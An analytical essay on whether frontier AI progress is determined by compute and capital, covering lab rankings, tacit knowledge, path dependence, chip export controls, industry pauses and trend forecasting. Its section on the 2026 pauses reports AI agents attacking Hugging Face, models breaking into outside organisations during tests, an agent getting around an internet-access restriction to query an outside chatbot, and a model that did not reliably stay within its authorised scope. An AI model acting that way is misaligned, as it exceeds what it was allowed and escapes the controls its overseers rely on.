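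As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis without those 16 models. DeepSeek-V3 then became the best model of the last period, with 10^25.8 FLOP and a score of 73.2%. Compute alone would have raised Llama 2's score to 66.0%, so some of the gain came from elsewhere. Compute is still the largest factor, at about four-fifths of the change in log-odds. (The appendix gives a total change for this pair that does not match the two scores, so this fraction uses the scores themselves.)

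The slope is a bigger worry because it was 0.467, rather than 0.789, among the larger half of the major developers' models. At that slope, 5,000 times the compute would have raised Llama 2's score only to 71%, so better methods and engineering would account for a good deal of GPT-4.5's score. The researchers found no significant change in the slope over time, but they did not resolve this difference between large and small models.

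They also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data don't record the compute a model uses while answering. When they put these models back, frontier progress depended less on scale, although compute remained the main factor. On their second benchmark, a set of hard mathematics problems, the compute share at the frontier was 73% to 75%, and the gap between models of one developer widened from 41 times to 186 times. The study is good evidence that nobody reached the frontier of early 2025 without a great deal of compute, but much weaker evidence about how well a given company would use that compute, especially now that so much of training is reinforcement learning.

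### xAI and Meta

Two well-funded companies have had very uneven results. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and hired researchers from established laboratories. Within about a year and a half, the company had built one of the world's largest clusters of AI chips, in Memphis. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*.

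In August 2026 xAI came close to the top of the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks and is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put Grok 4.6 at 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.3, from the spring, was 23 points below Grok 4.6.

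Meta had more money than xAI and a longer record, and three generations of its Llama models had been widely used outside the company. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes Llama as having lagged behind the rest of the industry. Meta set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which released its first model a year after Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* called that model the first step in a new scaling effort.

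Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index every few months, so scores from different versions are not comparable. Version 4.3, from September 2026, covers both companies. The scores here are from that version, except for Grok 4.6's, which is from a minor revision of it and appears in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 vs Grok 4.6*. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on both version 4.3 and the revision.

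| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 44 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.3 Flash | 42 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | 40 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 36 |

Meta and xAI were clearly competitive by then, which supports the economic view. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in July that one or two laboratories at a time had held the frontier for most of the period since late 2022, and that xAI, Meta, Moonshot and Zhipu had all come within single digits of the leader in about six weeks. This was new in the history of the index. But Moonshot and Zhipu are Chinese companies with far less money and restricted access to chips. xAI led Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash by only two points, and Zhipu had a stronger model than that.

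The order looked different a month later because Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced version 5 of its index in late October, with 60% of the weight on private tests or tests with unpublished answers. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Meta's newest large model, Muse Wonder, and its small model, Muse Ember, appear in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

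| Developer | Model | Version 5 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
| Meta | Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 33 | $0.60 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher than Meta's Muse Wonder at less than a fifth of the cost. Moonshot, which has a small fraction of Meta's money, scored two points higher than Meta. Meta did much better among cheaper models. Muse Ember matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at a third of the cost per task and beat DeepSeek's model at about a quarter of the cost. This resembles the regression, in which developers differed most in how well they made small models. Meta can afford to sell below cost, though, so its low prices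 may overstate its efficiency.

In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 on this index, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the top models all tied at 62 if Fable ran below maximum effort. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI therefore look close to interchangeable on the index. Meta, which planned to spend on a similar scale, was nearly 20 points behind them.

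People who use the models notice smaller differences. The platform Arena shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Muse Wonder came fourth overall in Arena's ranking for the last week of November, with a rating of 1512 against the leader's 1527. A 15-point gap means users would prefer the leader's answer about 52% of the time. No Grok model was in the top ten.

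Arena's separate ranking for building web pages spreads the models out more. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1822, and xAI's Grok 4.7 was 29th with 1639, a gap that means users would prefer Fable's work about three times in four. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored higher than Grok 4.7, at 1659, and a small model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi was level with Grok at 1637. In August, Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would exceed all the models then available, as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported. In November he conceded that the next version, Grok 4.8, would not be as good as Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September. He forecast that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 in two or three months.

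### Skill that papers leave out

Money and chips can't explain why Meta fell behind in 2025 or why xAI trailed in late 2026. One possible explanation is tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that experts don't or can't write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found that no team had built a working one from written instructions alone. The teams that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already made one work.

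Training a large model probably involves a good deal of such knowledge. Brundage, who thinks a team needs only scale and skill, called the scaling of models at OpenAI "an enormously skillful endeavor". In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, results depended a good deal on details such as numerical precision. A team that has run many large training projects knows which of the many such details matter, while less experienced rivals may have to waste computing time finding out. xAI has recently taken on more of this work itself. According to IBTimes UK, it replaced two widely used software packages in its training and serving systems with its own code, some of it based on work by SpaceX's Starlink engineers, and its staff spent a long time cleaning data for Grok 4.8. Outsiders can't yet tell whether any of this improved the model.

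Companies can buy tacit knowledge by hiring the people who have it. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work, and offered researchers at rival laboratories packages reportedly worth $100 million or more. Within a year, Meta released the model Muse Spark. This supports the economic view, although acquiring skill this way takes longer than ordering hardware and doesn't guarantee first place.

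Modest differences in skill become very valuable when budgets are large, so the size of these offers doesn't prove that a few people are irreplaceable. If a company spends $1 billion a year on compute and a researcher can make that spending 10% more efficient, the researcher is worth about $100 million a year to it. Another researcher who could make it 9% more efficient would be nearly as good.

Factories can make more chips for the AI industry, but the supply of experienced researchers is limited in the short run. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta adds to Meta's team only by leaving OpenAI's. To use invented numbers, if ten companies each need 50 people who have run a frontier training project, and only 300 such people exist, at most six companies can be fully staffed, however much money all ten have. The pool grows as projects train new people, but during such a shortage, each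 of the ten teams could be replaceable even though all ten could not succeed at once.

Chance could also explain Meta's recovery. Since models from one developer vary so much in efficiency, a company that has just released an unusually weak one will probably do better next time even if it changes nothing. Meta changed its leaders, staff and methods all at once, so it is hard to say what the expensive hiring contributed. Luck may also partly explain the success of the leading companies' latest models.

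### Teams that never appear in the rankings

Every comparison so far leaves out teams that spent money and released nothing. The regression excludes them partly by design, since a company counted as a major developer only if it had well-known, high-performing models, or more than three models in the data and at least one with an adjusted score above 30%. Mertens and colleagues got similar results when they added IBM, Mistral and Tencent, but these companies had released models too.

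Companies that do release models also hide their failures. Meta, for example, never released Llama 4 Behemoth, and nobody outside the companies knows how many other projects ended like that. If a company trained three models, released only the best, and had the same spread of results as the developers in the regression, it would look about 3.4 times as efficient as it is.

Thinking Machines Lab is a partial exception, because its money, staff and results are all partly visible. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 with other senior people from OpenAI. It raised about $2 billion in its first year, roughly four times Epoch AI's estimate of what xAI spent to train Grok 4. Its staff had run large training projects elsewhere, so it counts as a capable team. By November 2026 it was selling lower-cost models, according to PYMNTS. One of them, Inkling 2 Small,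 was 28th in the web-page ranking that IT之家 reported, just ahead of Grok 4.7. The company had no models in the top ten of that ranking or the overall one.

A defender of the economic view can reasonably object that $2 billion is little by 2026 standards, or that the company chose to make small models. Microsoft is a similar case. It has as much money as any developer and had one of the highest efficiency estimates in the regression, yet it had no model in either top ten. For years it could sell OpenAI's models instead of training its own, so its absence may reflect a decision about what to build. Neither company can be counted as a success or a clear failure.

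Leading has required capital on the scale of the largest companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which shared the top of the index in November 2026, all spend billions of dollars a year, and the developers that spent less and came close on public tests were much further behind on private ones. But capital has not been enough to guarantee a lead. Meta's Llama 4 fell short despite ample money and an experienced team, and xAI had not caught up again by November despite its enormous cluster. Matching the previous year's frontier takes much less money, as Moonshot and DeepSeek have shown, though the leaders' models may have helped them. The evidence supports a weaker form of the economic claim, that several well-funded teams could each replace the leader within about a year, but nobody can identify those teams from their budgets alone.

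## Whether accidents or deliberate choices change the course

If several teams could each replace the leader, stopping any one team would change little. In its strongest form, the economic view is that luck, laws and collective restraint would also change little, because the outcome is fixed.

People might change the course of a technology in four ways. They might delay it, change the order in which related technologies arrive (for example, by having a vaccine ready before a disease spreads), change its form (as a country does when it builds railways instead of motorways), or avoid it permanently. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation may be possible, but they expect roughly the same order and form whatever anyone chooses. A change in order or form, or permanent avoidance, would therefore be evidence against their view.

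### Early luck that lasts

Luck can change the course. Economists call a process path-dependent if its outcome depends on early events, even minor ones, and not only on which option is best. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout of the 1870s survived because typists had learned it and employers bought the machines that typists knew. He cited US Navy trials from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a rival layout paid for itself within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the trials were badly designed, that the rival layout's inventor had probably been involved in them, and that a later government test found no benefit from retraining.

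The mechanism doesn't depend on whether David was right about keyboards. W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how it can work even when every buyer chooses sensibly. Two technologies compete, half the buyers prefer each one, and the buyers arrive in random order. A buyer's benefit from a technology is

benefit = p + r × n

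where p is how much the buyer likes it for its own sake, n is the number of people who already use it and r is the benefit each of them adds. Suppose every buyer likes their favourite 10 points more than the alternative, and r is 1. Once one technology is 11 users ahead, even people who prefer the other will choose it. The lead moves up and down like a running count of coin tosses, and on average it takes 11² = 121 buyers to reach 11 in one direction. From then on everyone buys the leader, and only the order of arrival decided which one that was. Arthur also showed that a technology with a good start can lock out one that would have become better with the same number of users. He suggested that this had happened with nuclear reactors, where the dominant design grew out of one for American submarines.

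If one technology is much better for everybody from the start, luck matters far less. Allan Dafoe thinks this is the usual case. He studied the history of technology as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that people probably overstate path dependence. He suspects that costs and benefits would usually have led to the same path, though some argue that electric cars or wind power could have won much earlier with more investment.

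### Chips made for games

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made a similar argument about AI in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She says a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had the main method for training them by the 1980s and were using it on images by 1989, but ordinary processors did only a few operations at a time, so large networks were too slow to be practical.

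Graphics chips draw video game scenes by doing the same simple arithmetic on thousands of points at once. Neural networks use much the same arithmetic. Gamers paid for the development of these chips, and in 2007 Nvidia released software that made them easier to program for other purposes.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards, of a kind that sold for around $500, to train AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters. It learned to recognise objects from 1.2 million photographs in five to six days. The team entered a combination of several versions in the annual ImageNet competition. The correct label was missing from the entry's top five predictions 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The cards also affected the network's design, because neither had enough memory for all of it. The team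 put half on each card and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

Nobody bought gaming cards to advance AI, so their role in it was an accident. How much that accident changed is harder to say. The Toronto team was not the only one using graphics cards. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had won a traffic-sign recognition contest in 2011 with networks trained on them. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion parameters without graphics cards, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, researchers from Stanford and Nvidia trained one of the same size in a couple of days on three machines with graphics cards. Without video games, a company as rich as Google could still have trained large networks, but a university group could not have afforded to, and progress would probably have been slower for some years.

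Dafoe describes breakthroughs like this as having a time window. An idea can't succeed before computing is cheap enough, and it is unlikely to first succeed much later, because any doctoral student can try it once computing is very cheap. That seems right for AlexNet, but its window lasted years, since Nvidia's software had been available for five years by then and the ImageNet photographs for three. A few years' uncertainty fits the view that someone would have done it eventually, but not the view that any capable team would reach the same milestone within months.

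### The bitter lesson

Accidents of this kind may matter less in the long run. Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research show general methods winning in the end if they can use ever more compute. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a cruder method based on search or learning overtakes the program as compute gets cheaper. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

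Sutton's lesson supports the economic view, because anyone with money can buy cheap compute and benefit from it without special insight. But the lesson favours a very broad class of methods. LSTMs and Transformers both learn from data and improve with more compute, so his essay would not have helped a researcher in 2016 choose between them.

Graphics chips suit the Transformer better than the LSTM. An LSTM reads one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle during training. A Transformer can process every token of a training text at once, and its inventors gave this as one of their reasons for the design. The estimate that attributes a large share of the efficiency gains since 2012 to the Transformer doesn't include this advantage, because it counts operations and ignores how long they take.

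So Hooker and Sutton can both be right. Cheap compute made it likely that some general learning method would win, and the chips on sale helped determine which one. Chip companies now design their products around the winning method, which makes the alternatives look worse than they would on chips designed for them. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a type of image network that runs slowly on chips built for more common designs. A team whose better idea needed a different chip would have to raise money for the chip before it could show that the idea was better. Accidents have therefore probably affected the form of today's AI and shifted its milestones by a few years, though there would be no record of a better approach that was never tested.

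### Technologies people have held back

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people have restricted some technologies, but they argue that AI is different. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at nearly the same cost. Human cloning has been possible for only about a generation, and it would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country any advantage over its rivals. They think the real test is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and give an immediate advantage. Many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They think AI is like nuclear weapons because a nation that refused it would quickly fall behind.

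The three cases are less clear-cut than this. Nuclear power supports the point about substitutes, but it also shows how much the form of a technology can vary. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany, a neighbour with similar income and the same scientific knowledge, closed its last one in 2023. Cloning is weak evidence for either side because few people wanted cloned children, so it barely tests whether societies can give up a technology they want.

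Nuclear weapons are the most informative case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. Germany, Japan and several others could have made them and chose not to. Treaties, controls on enriched uranium and plutonium, and American promises to defend allies all helped. Barnett and colleagues could answer that American protection was a substitute for a bomb, and that nine nuclear powers are enough to show that humanity did not avoid the technology. Both points are fair, but governments did limit who has the weapons for over 60 years, even though the weapons gave an advantage as large and as quick as any in history.

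Drago replies that people can create a substitute where none exists. Solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels for decades, and governments subsidised them until they could. He overstates renewables' current share of electricity as close to half (it was about a third in 2025), but the example still supports his point. Whether a technology has a substitute can depend on what people paid to develop earlier. For AI, he proposes two substitutes for full automation: models that are each trained to serve one person, and powerful programs for narrow tasks, such as AlphaFold. He admits that he can't guarantee they would compete with it. He has a commercial interest in the proposal because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building such personal models.

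Drago's other main example is AI itself. Google published the Transformer design when secrecy might have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a nonprofit supported by donors who expected no return. He thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence on GPT-3, which probably arrived about a year earlier than it otherwise would have, although a long series of such choices could have a larger effect than any one of them.

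His objection that no evidence could count against the thesis is stronger. If nobody develops a technology, Barnett and colleagues can say that it offered no decisive advantage. They could avoid this problem by judging a technology's advantage beforehand. They have done so for AI, but they give no date, so their prediction can't be proved wrong.

It is also odd to recruit engineers to bring about something inevitable. Drago compares this to Marx writing a pamphlet to start a revolution that he called a law of history. Barnett and colleagues can reply that they want the benefits sooner, including medical cures for people alive today. This is consistent, but it concedes that a small company can affect when the change happens. Keller concludes that they have to defend speed on its merits, because a faster transition leaves society less time to prepare. Keller also thinks that slowing down does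 harm, and expects opposition to self-driving cars, for example, to lead to many deaths.

### When competition takes the choice away

Dafoe explains more generally when choices last, based on a theory he published in 2015. A group can ignore a new technology as long as no adopter can take away the group's customers, resources or territory. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he accepted the old saying that technology only opens a door, but added that military and economic competition "forces us through". The theory also explains why scholars disagree so much. Those who study a single workshop or design team see people making free choices, while those who study centuries see trends that nobody chose. Both can be correct, because competition removes unsuccessful choices only slowly.

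His main case is Japan. For over 200 years its Tokugawa rulers kept firearms under tight control, and the country fell far behind Europe in military technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. The story is slightly too neat, since Japanese gunsmiths never entirely stopped making guns. But it shows that a society can refuse a powerful technology for a very long time, though only while rivals can't easily reach its territory.

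On this account, steering is hardest when a technology offers a large advantage and even one strong rival is willing to use it. It is easier when all the strong rivals agree, or when the safer course has few drawbacks. Dafoe points out that inventions could in principle come in a different order, with the seat belt invented before the car. He supports efforts to change the order and considers AI safety research one of them, but he doubts that they are easy, because a planner has to find two workable paths that others are not already pursuing and then predict the consequences of each.

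Competition also drives progress through what people expect their rivals to do. Fisher and Severini trace this part of the argument to the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 called a machine-driven transformation of humanity inevitable because technology was accelerating. Ten years later he added that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines before their rivals did. Fisher and Severini distinguish believers who are certain of the transformation from those who think it merely likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is in the second group because his forecast depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible. To be certain, a believer has to be sure that intelligence does not depend on biology, that the past is a good guide over very long periods and that progress will stay exponential.

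They conclude that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across many kinds of task, becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was and raced to build it. The belief could still be true, but the outcome depends partly on what a few dozen executives and officials expect of one another. Those expectations can change faster than physical limits or chip prices, though one person changing their mind alone would achieve little.

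### What chip controls did

The American controls on chip exports to China are a test of these ideas in AI. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of chips above certain limits on computing speed and on how fast the chips exchange data. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers. It had the same main computing speed as the banned H100 but exchanged data with other chips less than half as fast. A year later the United States banned the H800 too, but by then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of them.

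The controls changed the form of Chinese AI. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Because the connections between chips were slow, its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. They also limited each token to sub-networks on at most four servers. With unrestricted chips, they would have had less reason to do either. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip bans were his company's problem and that money never had been.

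Any delay caused by the export controls is harder to measure. Zhipu AI spends less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic, a shortage equivalent to at least 17 months of growth in the largest training runs. Yet it reached GPT-5's score on Epoch's index only two months after Anthropic did, so methods that need less compute, and possibly distillation, probably made up for much of the shortage. Zhipu also has far less money, so some of the shortage would exist even without the controls. The controls could have contributed to the lag of several months found in most comparisons, but nobody can say by how much.

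The policy has been unsteady. The United States blocked Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, in April 2025 and agreed that summer to allow it again. The controls also give Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a reason to catch up and less foreign competition at home. Dafoe warns more generally that attempts to steer a system sometimes provoke reactions that work against them.

Barnett and colleagues cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early 19th century, which failed because people smuggled the designs abroad. Advanced chips are harder to copy than spinning machines because very few factories can make them, even with the design. A chip embargo could therefore last longer than Britain's ban, though it would still delay rivals more than stop them.

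### The pauses of 2026

Export controls are aimed at a rival, but in 2026 two AI companies restricted their own training. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

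OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access during a training run and put questions to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company ended that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It planned to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

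These decisions show that a leading developer can stop for a while even while competing with others, which a strict economic view would not predict. They were also attempts to change the order of events by putting safeguards in place before more capable models arrived. But the delays were short. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by only about 6% in two weeks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and is still among the leaders.

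OpenAI also had commercial motives for its restraint. A model that exceeds its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a bad product that could expose its maker to lawsuits and new regulation. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a company would hold back a model that was safe to sell but undesirable for society.

### What an extra year would take

The extra year or two that Amodei called for in September is a much longer delay. The dates when developers reached GPT-5's score give a rough idea of how many companies would have to take part. The table assumes that some companies hold back at that level and the rest keep to their actual schedules.

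| Companies that hold back | Next to reach the score | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Google | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI and Google | Anthropic | 6.0 months |
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Zhipu AI and Meta | 8.0 months |
| All American companies | Zhipu AI | 8.0 months |

The real delays could be longer, because followers would have had less to learn from the leaders. They could also be shorter if followers hurried to win the customers the leaders had turned away. Judging by these dates, though, restraint by every American company would have delayed progress by less than a year. A longer delay would need China's participation or a much wider gap between the two countries.

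Developers could slow growth instead of stopping it. If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases 25-fold in two years. To spread that increase over three years, developers would have to cut growth to about 2.9-fold a year, or to about 2.2-fold to spread it over four. Growth would have to be slower still to offset improvements in methods.

Other companies welcomed Amodei's proposal more than they acted on it. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). At the end of September, President Trump and the heads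 of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released stronger models that autumn. This roughly fits Dafoe's account, since companies accepted the measures that put them at little competitive disadvantage.

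### Delay and permanent avoidance

Deliberate choices have delayed individual AI models and changed how some developers build them. There is less evidence that anyone can change the order of major advances in AI, and none that people can permanently avoid a capability once it is feasible and valuable. A lasting ban would also get harder to enforce as training got cheaper. Training Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold a year and chips kept improving at 49% a year, a model of the same quality would cost about $160 ten years later. The cost would be much higher under a ban, because methods would improve more slowly if fewer people could run experiments. But even if it were a thousand times higher, about $160,000, many small groups could afford it.

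This calculation applies to a capability that somebody has already demonstrated. If nobody has, teams have no papers, released models or outputs to learn from, and no proof that the investment would pay off. A ban would be much easier to maintain at that stage but much harder to agree on, because governments would have to give up the benefits before they had seen the danger.

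## How well economic trends have forecast AI progress

The weakest version of the economic view is that an outsider can forecast AI progress by extending past trends. Anyone can check how well this method has worked, starting with ordinary products such as plastics and solar panels.

### The cost of other technologies

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several forecasting rules on 62 technologies. According to the abstract, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law (the experience curve) gave the best forecasts, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by the same percentage every year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two rules usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. The two rules make nearly the same prediction while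 production grows steadily, so these results are little help in judging which would hold up if investment in AI fell sharply.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such a forecast should be. Their method takes the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the past m years and assumes that it will continue. They treat each year's deviation from the average as a permanent shock, so that a bad year leaves cost higher from then on. The error then has two sources. New shocks accumulate over the t years of the forecast, and the average itself may be wrong, which matters more the further ahead one looks. Together they give

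variance of the error = s² × (t + t²/m)

where s is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. Because s is itself an estimate from few data points, the range has to be wider than a normal distribution would suggest, and Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution instead.

They tested this by making 6,391 forecasts across 53 technologies. Each forecast started from a past date, used only the five most recent yearly changes, and extended up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A likely reason is that good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel out less often than the formula assumes.

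This is a good result for trend forecasting, but it relies on a selection that a forecaster in 1970 could not have made. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They also found that faster-improving technologies have noisier trends. If AI followed the line they fitted to this relationship and its cost fell threefold a year, a one-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of about 2.3. No technology in their data improved that fast, so this estimate is itself an extrapolation.

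### A five-year forecast for AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is not a cost. But it has tended to rise by similar amounts each year while compute multiplied, so it can take the place of the logarithm of cost in the formula. The record scores at the end of each year, from the table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, are:

| End of year | Best model | ECI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
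| 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | +9.6 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | +7.2 |
| 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | +16.5 |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | +11.7 |

The average change is 11.2 points a year and s is 3.95. After five years of average growth, the record would be about 210 at the end of 2030. With m = 4 and t = 5, the variance is 15.6 × (5 + 25/4) = 176, so the standard deviation is 13.3 points. Because the series is so short, a 95% range extends 3.18 standard deviations either way, from 168 to 252. On the average trend, the record would pass 168 in spring 2027 and 252 in autumn 2034, so the forecast for 2030 is uncertain by nearly four years of progress in each direction.

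If the squared errors were twice as large, as they were for other technologies, the range would be 151 to 270, with its lower end below the 2025 record. Using every model release instead of year-end scores would help less than one might expect, because the average change depends only on the first and last scores. Even if 3.95 were exactly right, the range would be 184 to 236. The earliest scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's interval for GLaM is 89 to 116.

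A one-year forecast is much better, with a 95% range of 14 points either way instead of 42. By June 2026 the record was about 161, compared with about 160 on the trend line.

### The break of 2024

The record began rising faster during the period these five scores cover. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the record grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, which is roughly 90% faster. The record in April 2024 was 127.3. At 8 points a year, it would have reached Gemini 3 Pro's score in August 2027, but Google released that model 21 months earlier, in November 2025.

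Spending on training did not predict this, because training compute had been growing at a fairly steady rate. The change in method is a better explanation. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year.

The spending figures did not show when the break would come or how large it would be, even if, as a defender of the economic view could argue, money made some such method likely by paying for strong base models and many experiments. The break also took a long time to see in hindsight. Epoch's analysis includes a model released on 17 December 2025, so the analysis appeared at least 20 months after the change it describes.

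Trends have forecast AI progress better between changes in its pace. For *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested them on data left out of the fit. Three measures showed an acceleration, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. Someone who drew a new line early in 2025 could have forecast the rest of the year fairly well.

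The size of the break depends partly on the scale, because different assumptions about how benchmark scores relate to ability could make it sharper or gentler. *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same gain as going from 85 to 100. But growth in METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time, also sped up, by about 40% in October 2024, so the break is probably more than an artefact of Epoch's index.

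The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose reasoning models took the lead and for a while set the trend for the industry. Anthropic's models showed no comparable change that year. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's best score rose about 12 points a year from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus and about 13 a year from then until November 2025, which fits this account. The pace of the whole frontier can therefore depend on when one company adopts one method, and a forecaster who looks only at total investment would miss this.

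### How fast task lengths grow

METR calculates a model's 50% time horizon by fitting a curve that relates its chance of success on each software task to how long the task takes people. The result is an average over very uneven abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

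At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the time horizon should have grown from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 to a little over 80 minutes by August 2025, when GPT-5 appeared. The actual increase corresponds to a doubling about every four months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Although all three rates come from the same kind of data, over two years the horizon would grow 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time, 48-fold at 131 days and almost 300-fold at 89 days.

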